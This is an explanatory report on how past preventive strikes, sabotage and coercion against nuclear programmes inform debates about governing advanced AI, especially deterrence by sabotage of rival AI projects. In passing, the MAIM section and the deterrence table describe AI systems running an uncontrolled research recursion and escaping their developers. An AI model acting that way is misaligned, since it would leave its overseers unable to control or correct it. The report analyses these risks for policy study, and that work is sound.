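# What past uses of force and coercion teach about governing dangerous new technologies

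## Preventive force, coercion and dual-use technology

Since 1945 governments have repeatedly tried to keep rivals from acquiring dangerous technology. They have refused to sell parts, frozen bank accounts, sent inspectors, secretly wrecked machinery, bombed reactors and, in Iraq in 2003, overthrown a government. Most of these efforts concerned nuclear weapons, and fewer concerned chemical and biological ones. People now cite this record in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because some officials and researchers expect a state close to building a very powerful AI system to alarm its rivals as much as a state close to building a nuclear bomb. The system they have in mind is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

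### Prevention, pre-emption and the law

Pre-emptive action is force used against an attack that the defender believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force at the start of the June 1967 war. Egypt had massed troops on the Israeli border and had closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to strike, but the threat was close and visible.

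Preventive action is force or sabotage meant to stop a threat that may arise later. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad, because Israel's government feared the reactor would eventually produce material for a nuclear bomb. Iraq had no nuclear bomb at the time and was not about to attack.

Governments and writers use "pre-emptive" loosely, which matters because pre-emption has much stronger legal standing than prevention. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), calls a response to an imminent attack "anticipatory" and keeps "pre-emptive" for a middle case, in which an enemy has begun something tangible that will soon become an attack. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 invoked "the principle and logic of pre-emption" while defending force even when the time and place of an enemy's attack remained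 uncertain, which many lawyers would call prevention. Some writers on AI likewise call a strike "pre-emptive" when the danger they have in mind is years away.

The law starts from the United Nations Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against another state in Article 2(4) and preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. Some eminent lawyers, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, took those words to mean that a state must wait until the attack has begun. Deeks considers this a minority view today. Most lawyers accept an exception for imminent attacks, which they trace to the burning of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat, in 1837. Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* recounts that the boat was ferrying men and supplies to a rebel leader in Canada. British forces crossed the border and burned it. In the diplomatic exchange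 that followed, the two governments settled on the test that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Almost nothing meets that test if it is applied strictly, and a preventive strike fails it by definition. After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a panel of former officials to consider, among other questions, whether a state could nevertheless act alone against a distant but terrible danger. The panel's report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), used the example of a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons with allegedly hostile intent. The panel concluded that a government with good evidence of such a danger should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat however far off. If the Council declines, the panel reasoned, there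 is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. No state may make the decision by itself, because "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

The panel also proposed five tests for any use of force that the Council considers:

- whether the threat is serious enough;
- whether averting it is the main purpose;
- whether every non-military option has been explored;
- whether the force is the minimum necessary;
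- whether acting is likely to leave matters worse than not acting.

Supporters of preventive action dispute the claim about time, arguing that the last chance to stop a threat may come long before the threat itself. For example, bombing a reactor after it has started up can scatter radioactive material, which the panel acknowledged as an argument for acting early. Some lawyers would therefore allow force in the last window in which it can still work, although Deeks explains that they also ask for strong evidence that the enemy has both the intent and the capacity to attack.

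Governments have reacted to preventive strikes less consistently than the rules would suggest. After Osirak, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also noted that Iraq had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and that the agency was satisfied with how they were working. Yet when Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor near al-Kibar in Syria on 6 September 2007, hardly any government objected, although Syria too was some way from a weapon. Deeks notes that Syria had built in secret, probably with North Korean help, and that the CIA soon published a strong case about what the building was for. She doubts that these differences fully explain the contrast and suggests that states may be growing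 more tolerant of early action against weapons of mass destruction, but adds that one case cannot establish this.

A company or government training an AI model is not carrying out an armed attack and, on most readings, is not about to, so bombing its data centre would be preventive and would need the UN Security Council's approval. The United States and China, which figure in most of these scenarios, can each veto that approval. Because Article 2(4) covers threats as well as attacks, even a standing promise to destroy a rival's data centres would need a legal defence.

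### From export controls to invasion

Coercion means using threats, sanctions, denial of supplies or limited force to change another party's behaviour. The target can still refuse and accept the consequences. Destroying a reactor or occupying a country removes that choice, though a government may bomb one site partly to frighten the owner of another. The tools below are ordered from least to most violent.

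Export controls are the mildest of these measures. A government forbids its companies to sell listed goods to certain buyers, as the United States has done since October 2022 with sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy is still in dispute. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was introducing its experts' views on whether and how to restrict China's access to such chips (CNAS 2026). Sanctions go further, cutting a country or named people off from trade, banking or travel. They involve no shooting, but they can greatly harm ordinary people, as the embargo on Iraq did in the 1990s.

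Outsiders may also demand to enter a country and inspect what it has, under threat of something worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international supervision. A Stanley Center conference report notes that the Council's resolutions required this disarmament to be verifiable and held out the possibility of armed intervention, even though its members could not agree in early 2003 on whether force was justified. Inspectors may do much the same work under a treaty, but in that case the state has chosen to accept them.

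Sabotage damages a programme without open war, and often without anyone admitting to it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin until they broke apart. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel. Air strikes do their damage openly and in minutes, but only to what the attacker can find and reach. Invasion removes that limit because troops can search a whole country and replace its government, but it kills far more people and costs far more money than any of the other methods.

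### What makes a technology dual-use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Almost any technology is dual-use in a weak sense, since armies use even lorries. The hard cases are those in which a state's civilian activity completes most of the work needed to build a weapon.

Uranium enrichment is a dual-use technology. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90%. A plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%, because there is far more unwanted material to remove in the early stages.

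Civilian and military uses overlap even more in microbiology, where even small tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines or animal feed can also grow anthrax. Iraq told UN inspectors that its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed, and admitted only in 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin there.

The scarce ingredient in AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. CNAS (2025) describes amassing vast quantities of it as the current route to breakthrough capabilities. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot, search for new drugs or train a model that finds weaknesses in a power grid's software. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang compare chips with uranium. States that secured uranium could negotiate treaties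 and limit the spread of weapons, and all three expect control of chips to carry similar weight. The comparison is weaker when it comes to inspection, because an inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched but can't tell by looking at a chip what it has been used to train.

Dual use makes preventive action hard to justify because the equipment alone does not prove what its owner intends. The resolution on Osirak affirmed the right of Iraq and every other state to peaceful nuclear programmes. An attacker has to argue that a particular programme is, or will become, a cover for weapons work, and usually has to rely on secret intelligence.

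### The episodes in outline

| Date | Episode | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Some Western public figures urge threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it has the bomb | Proposed preventive war |
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | Proposed agreement |
| Early 1960s | US officials consider crippling China's nuclear programme | Proposed strike or sabotage |
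| 1968 | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | Agreement with inspections |
| 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature | Agreement without routine inspections |
| 7 June 1981 | Israel bombs the Osirak reactor in Iraq | Air strike |
| 1991 | The Security Council orders Iraq to disarm under supervision | Demanded inspections, sanctions |
| 1994 | The United States weighs bombing North Korea's Yongbyon site, then signs the Agreed Framework | Proposed strike, then agreement |
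| March 2003 | A US-led coalition invades Iraq | Invasion |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel bombs a reactor near al-Kibar in Syria | Air strike |
| 2010 | Security researchers discover Stuxnet | Sabotage |
| 2015 | Iran and six powers agree limits on Iranian enrichment | Agreement with inspections |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | Export controls |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombs Iranian nuclear sites | Air strikes |
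| 2026 | Air strikes hit Iran again | Air strikes |

### Why the question is live in 2026

Governments now treat advanced AI as a security matter. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two AI races with China, and that the familiar contest for commercial dominance was only the first. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) points out that the memorandum's fifth page refers in passing to "the AI arms race" as an established fact.

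Planners have also begun to rehearse crises involving AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants, led by a simulated National Security Advisor, work through a crisis set off by AGI. In *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, members of Congress played the US side in a cyber crisis that begins in summer 2027, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

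*Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, contains the most direct discussion of intervention. One of its nine recommendations is that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Press coverage made this sound stronger. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Stokes on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and on the fact that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. The report recommends only a rehearsal, and it also urges new diplomatic channels with China. Still, a mainstream think tank had included forcible intervention among the things Washington should prepare for.

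Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the AI company Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. That option would be of little use unless each side could tell whether the other had paused.

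### Four views

One camp wants states to be ready to use force. Its best-known advocates, Hendrycks and colleagues, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They note that fear of a rival's rise once led even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. MAIM has drawn close scrutiny from within AI policy research. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks it down into three claims and two conclusions to test each.

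The same history leads others to distrust force chosen out of fear. Their central case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US and British governments justified by citing weapons that did not exist. They see a similar danger in talk of an AI race. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, and that the figures come from people who profit from them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern with preventing the misuse of AI became a specific concern with China.

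A third group would negotiate limits with inspections, as governments did for nuclear material. Their case is that countries share the danger. A commentary on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at a leading Beijing university, argues that some of the gravest AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. Such an agreement needs a way for each party to verify that the others are keeping it. This view is compatible with some readiness to use force, since somebody has to decide what happens when an inspector finds a violation or is refused entry.

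The remaining view is that people should stop reasoning from nuclear history. A bomb programme produces a recognisable object and, usually, a test that seismographs can detect. AGI may arrive without any such sign. CNAS allows that its emergence could be "neither discrete nor observable", and that a state which had it might struggle to turn it into power. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) even considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues considered comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press, but rejected them because they fail to convey the security stakes. A sceptic would reply that those stakes are what is in dispute, and that hardly anyone who started from the comparison with electricity would have ended up proposing to bomb infrastructure.

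## The case for being ready to sabotage or strike

Some people want governments to be ready to attack a rival's AI projects. They argue that a state whose rival will soon be far stronger may not be able to safely rely on any promise, and that the ability to wreck the rival's project gives both sides a reason to hold back. Few of them think war is a good way to settle a dispute over technology. They draw on the academic study of why states fight and on nuclear deterrence.

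### Why a rising rival's promises may not be enough

Wars kill people and destroy wealth, so two governments that could foresee the result of a war should both prefer to agree on a settlement close to that result without fighting. Yet wars keep happening, and the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), called this the central puzzle about war. He wanted reasons that would hold even for rational leaders, and put most weight on two. The first is that governments know more than their rivals do about their own strength and determination, and can gain by misrepresenting both. The second, which political scientists call a commitment problem, is that governments cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain because no higher authority can enforce it.

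Suppose one state is stronger now, but its rival will soon have a decisive weapon. The rival can sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it has the weapon, it can reopen the bargain, and the other state will be too weak to object. Fearon argued that the rival's growing power doesn't cause preventive war by itself, since the stronger state could accept that growth if it could trust the rival not to exploit it. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, where power is about to shift so far and so fast that no concession today makes up for what a state stands to lose later.

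An example with made-up numbers shows when attacking is worthwhile. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. If the stronger state goes to war now, it wins the stakes of both periods with probability p and, win or lose, loses c₁ in the fighting, so war now is worth 2p − c₁ on average.

If it waits, the most the rival can offer in the first period is the whole stake, worth 1. In the second period the rival need concede only what the other state could get by fighting at that point. Without the new weapon in play, that is p − c₂, where c₂ is the cost of the later war. If the rival has built the weapon, the chance of beating it falls to q, and the later war is worth only q − c₂. Call r the probability that the rival is building the weapon. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + (1 − r)p + rq − c₂, and war now pays if

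r(p − q) > 1 − p + c₁ − c₂.

The left side is how far the state should expect its chances of winning to fall if it waits. The right side is what the state loses by fighting early. It swaps a certain prize for a gamble and suffers any extra losses from the earlier war. The table uses p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.2.

| Cost of war now (c₁) | Value of war now | Value of waiting if the rival is certainly building | War now pays if r is above |
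|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | about 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | about 67% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | never |

Suppose war would bring only small losses, as in the top row, and the rival is certainly building its weapon. A deal that gave the stronger state 1 now and 0.7 later would leave both sides better off than fighting. The stronger state would get 1.7 instead of 1.6, and the rival would keep 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from war before counting its own losses. But once the rival has its weapon, it need offer only 0.1, so the stronger state has no reason to believe a promise of 0.7.

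In the example, the decision to attack also depends heavily on the losses the government expects from a war. If it expects small losses, it can find it worthwhile to attack on a one-in-six suspicion, even though the rival is probably innocent. If the expected losses rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the same government needs to be two-thirds sure. The formula includes only the attacker's interests, so it leaves out the people killed on the other side.

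Sabotage is easier to justify in these terms. Suppose a covert attack has probability k of stopping the weapon and brings the attacker a loss of s, including any retaliation, while the rest of the bargain stays the same. Sabotage is then better than doing nothing if rk(p − q) > s. With an even chance of success and a loss of 0.05, the threshold for r is again about 17%, no matter how destructive an open war would be. This is why people who want to be ready to act usually start with hacking and leave bombing for later. But the result depends on the victim's restraint, because if retaliation raises the loss to 0.3, sabotage is never better than doing nothing.

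*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that hidden information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of what it calls "pre-emptive" war, which this report would call preventive. Delaney has looked for ways around the problem. For example, the United States could adopt rules that forbid its AI models to help it overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard. Delaney thinks Washington might be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly, and finds it hard to imagine any promise binding a country that no longer had to fear outside pressure.

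### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

MAIM is an attempt to turn this fear into a stable arrangement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, restated the argument and answered several critics of the original proposal.

The case begins with a state that has sole access to AI systems better than any human scientist or engineer. Such a state might develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even become able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not simply trust that its intentions were good. Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia would not be reassured if America said its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only.

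The most plausible route to such a lead, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months matters little while people do the research, but if AI did it at machine speed, a rival that far behind might never catch up. A recursion could also end with nobody in control, because humans would supervise very little of it. Losing control would threaten the developer's allies as well as its enemies. It would also make the commitment problem worse, since a government cannot keep a promise about a system it does not control.

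Rivals therefore have a motive, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals also have the means. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay ahead.

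A state that raced for superintelligence should therefore expect sabotage, and knowing this should discourage it from racing. Rivals would not have to begin with their most destructive option, because MAIM includes an escalation ladder, a graded series of responses. Delaney, drawing partly on the original paper, lists some possible steps from mildest to most severe:

- cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of models;
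- deniable physical sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
- repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid;
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the United States.

Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Hendrycks and colleagues were guarded about missiles in the original paper, writing that if lesser measures failed, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters". Readers discussed this passage in an Alignment Forum thread, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. One welcomed the candour about this but complained that Hendrycks and colleagues kept describing what they wanted to happen as inevitable.

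Hendrycks and Khoja's main redline is recursion, in which AIs engineer the next generation of AI on their own. They consider disruption clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is doing this. Research in which AI only assists people does not cross this redline. They reject "AGI" as a trigger because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

They also want governments to talk regularly about which projects alarm them, let each other check where chips are and how data centres are being used, and avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because it would use the ability to attack as a route to an agreement. A wary state is unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it. Readiness to sabotage would provide some protection from the start,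 and inspections could gradually replace spying.

Under MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project before its owner can complete it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this preventive action as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this in September 2025, three months after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They consider this comparison closer than the one with mutual assured destruction, which the name MAIM invites. Under mutual assured destruction, each side deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate and destroy the other even after being hit first.

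The comparison captures the aim of stopping a programme before it produces a weapon, but it is weaker evidence that the arrangement would be mutual or stable. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and could not cripple an American programme in return. The word "ongoing" is also significant, because air strikes hit Iran again in 2026. However far these attacks set Iran back, a state that adopted this model should expect to act more than once.

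### Stokes's proposal for the United States

Most discussion of MAIM is about China trying to stop an American project. In the CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes also considered the United States trying to stop a Chinese one. The report divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. Besides the scenario exercise on intervention, it recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China reaches AGI first.

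In the body of the report, Stokes suggested that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage that Wilkins quoted. According to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes also wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres behind it, including preventive strikes before AGI existed. The story reached a wider audience under headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), although the line beneath that headline mentioned only espionage and cyber options.

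At an online event on 3 September, a week after the report came out, Stokes also suggested that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. An article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), repeated the *Post*'s account of these remarks and accused Stokes of turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It also acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy.

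Preparing for a decision is different from recommending one. An exercise might persuade officials that strikes would be disastrous, and it is better to learn this before a crisis. In the worked example, officials could use an exercise to estimate the cost of acting and the intelligence assessment to estimate r. But planning can also make an option seem more normal, and a rival that hears about it may start to prepare for an attack.

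Stokes's own doubt that a state could readily turn AGI into power gives some reason for restraint. If that doubt is justified, the power shift is smaller than MAIM's supporters fear. If q in the worked example is raised from 0.3 to 0.7, so that the rival's breakthrough hurts the other state without crippling it, the threshold for the least damaging war rises from about 17% to 50%.

Critics focused on the risk of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it reckless to bomb data centres over how China might later use them. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* that Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief in China's state media, had threatened that China would answer with missiles on the American homeland. Hu does not speak for the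 Chinese government, but American planners could hardly assume that it would do nothing.

### Whether rivals would believe the threat

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out and expects to be worse off as a result. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that MAIM meets this standard. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find each missing or uncertain for AI.

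| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear redline | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves by degrees |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | A state may hide a project, or its rivals may misjudge it |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to hit back | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows |
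| Effectiveness | Retaliation almost certainly devastates | The owner may rebuild, or train models elsewhere |
| Control | Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | Advanced AI may escape its developer |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the other will respond | Governments have no common rules yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions apply only to a system based on retaliation. Sabotage delays a project whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur, and the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike because it acts first. This is a good answer on attribution and the ability to hit back, but relying on sabotage makes visibility and effectiveness more important, because a state must be able to find a project and do lasting damage to it.

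The two sides also draw opposite lessons from American warnings about cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals as evidence that deterrence works without precise redlines, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But if those warnings deter attacks on the grid, they may well deter attacks on data centres too. The example therefore supports deterrence in general but counts against MAIM in the case its supporters discuss most, where the United States is ahead and China has to make the threat. Delaney answers that China could prove it was serious by escalating gradually, though how safely two nuclear powers could do that is a separate question.

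The United States might also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it fortifies its data centres, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed redlines, and it preserves the chance of a decisive American lead. Voters and politicians might prefer it, since slowing down under threat could look like giving in to blackmail.

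Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have questioned whether even a credible threat would deter. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, while one that defies the threat loses it only if it is attacked, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to a determined rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project. Defending the project diverts money from research, and tying the worst threats to the riskiest methods may push developers towards safer ones. A state that ignores warnings, demands for transparency and minor attacks also reveals its intentions, which would help others justify stronger measures. They could have added that a strike on a data centre destroys chips that also serve ordinary customers, so the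 owner would lose more than it would by cancelling one project. Still, much of their answer describes slowing a rival down, which is less than deterring it. If minor sabotage would set a state back about as much as complying, the deterrent has to come from the more violent steps, which are the hardest to threaten believably.

Rehman and colleagues also raise a moral objection, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They even argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Existing law offers little support for this, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

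Wildeford and Delaney, by contrast, describe missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. That taboo weakened in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran attacked commercial infrastructure during an existing war, which is different from starting a war to stop an AI project.

### Where the redline would fall

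A developer could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Even recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, so a company could keep a few people approving the work of thousands of AIs doing research and insist that its research was not fully automated.

Abecassis worries instead that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time at months to years. If those projections are wrong, the two would use the same inspections to enforce an earlier redline with a wider safety margin. That is a sensible fallback, but an earlier redline would cover more ordinary research, and a developer that was attacked would have a stronger case that the attack was unprovoked.

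They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. Delaney points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet near NATO territory must do before a NATO member shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would. A vague threat can work when both sides recognise roughly what counts as going too far. Air forces have had decades to learn this, but governments have no comparable experience with AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore put much weight on continuing talks, and accept that early acts of sabotage may have to serve as the warning if talks fail.

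Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened. The first estimate is a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would take action severe enough to delay American AI development by at least six months, and, if it did, about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is roughly 25%. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, but the calculation shows that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. The result is also hard to reconcile with the original paper's claim that MAIM already describes the position the AI powers are in.

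Governments might be right to pursue MAIM even if it is unlikely to come about, but its supporters would have to accept some uncomfortable policies. Delaney suggests they should favour data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor them and, if necessary, break in. Someone who would rather the United States race ahead should want nearly the opposite, with fortified data centres and a firm promise of severe retaliation.

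## The case from Iraq against acting on fear

MAIM depends on governments judging a rival's project accurately and responding proportionately. Critics who cite Iraq doubt that frightened governments can do this. They fear that after a shock, officials will overestimate the danger, choose a target that had little to do with the shock, and underestimate the consequences of using force.

### How the United States came to invade Iraq

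Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and it obstructed UN inspectors through much of the 1990s. The United States contained it with sanctions, no-fly zones and occasional bombing. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a small Washington think tank, urged President Clinton in an open letter to remove Saddam Hussein from power. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who would run the Pentagon from 2001, signed it. That October Congress passed a law making regime change official policy, but the law mainly offered aid to Iraqi opposition groups.

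When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the people who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy and against nation-building. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, wanted narrower sanctions and said in February that Iraq had no significant capability in weapons of mass destruction. Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Advisor and a Soviet specialist, had written in 2000 that regimes like Iraq's were living on borrowed time and were no cause for panic.

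On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Fifteen of the 19 hijackers were Saudi and none was Iraqi. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, Wolfowitz argued for striking Iraq when Bush's advisers met at Camp David that weekend. Bush chose to attack Afghanistan first, but in November he told Rumsfeld to update the plans for war with Iraq.

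The September 11 attacks made American officials less willing to accept risk, though the attacks gave them no new evidence about Iraqi weapons. Letters containing anthrax killed five more people that autumn, and Vice President Dick Cheney in particular feared that terrorists would next use a biological or nuclear weapon. Officials who had been content to contain Saddam Hussein now found it intolerable that he might one day supply such a weapon.

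The public campaign began in August 2002, when Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In October, Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covers mustard gas as well as nuclear bombs, so speakers could offer evidence about the first and warn about the second, which made the case sound stronger than it was. Officials also mentioned Iraq and al-Qaeda together so often that in August 2003, 69% of Americans told the *Washington Post* it was likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that intelligence did not support the administration's suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

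Congress authorised force in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. UN inspectors returned to Iraq only in late November. They had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when the invasion began on 20 March 2003, and American search teams found none afterwards.

Scholars still dispute why Bush chose war. *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II 1*, a discussion among academics twenty years after the invasion, leaves that question open, along with why the planning for the occupation was so inept. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), attributes less influence to the hawkish faction than most accounts do. He argues that Bush made the decision himself, out of fear of another attack and excessive confidence in American power. Keeping such factions out of office might help if one captured the policy, but almost any government could make the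 same mistake if fear changed the judgement of a president who had wanted a humble foreign policy.

### What the war cost

The invasion went quickly. Baghdad fell on 9 April, and within weeks the American occupation authority had dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs. These orders put hundreds of thousands of men, many of them armed, out of work. An insurgency followed, and then a civil war.

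Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that direct violence had killed about 281,000 to 315,000 Iraqi civilians by March 2023. These figures include people killed by insurgents and by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and seized Mosul in 2014. Nearly 4,500 American and 179 British service members died. In 2007 the UN refugee agency put the number of displaced Iraqis at more than four million.

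In late 2002, the White House budget director suggested that the war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Costs of War project put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, and at $2.9 trillion by 2050 including veterans' care. In February 2003, Rumsfeld told troops that the war might last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. American forces stayed until December 2011 and returned in 2014.

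Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* treats this optimism as a common cause of war. Leaders often attack because they believe a new technology will bring a quick and easy victory, as the Bush administration hoped precision weapons would in Iraq. According to the essay, a lead in AI could encourage the same belief. This is dangerous because officials who underestimate the losses a war will bring will also demand too little evidence before they start one, as in the worked example of a rising rival.

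The political damage came slowly. Bush won re-election in 2004, more than a year after the failure to find weapons had become obvious. The war then helped the Democrats win Congress in 2006 and helped Barack Obama, who had opposed it, defeat Hillary Clinton, who had voted for it, in the 2008 primaries. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. According to the US Army's own history of the war, Iran appeared to be the only victor.

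### Shlegeris's warning about AI

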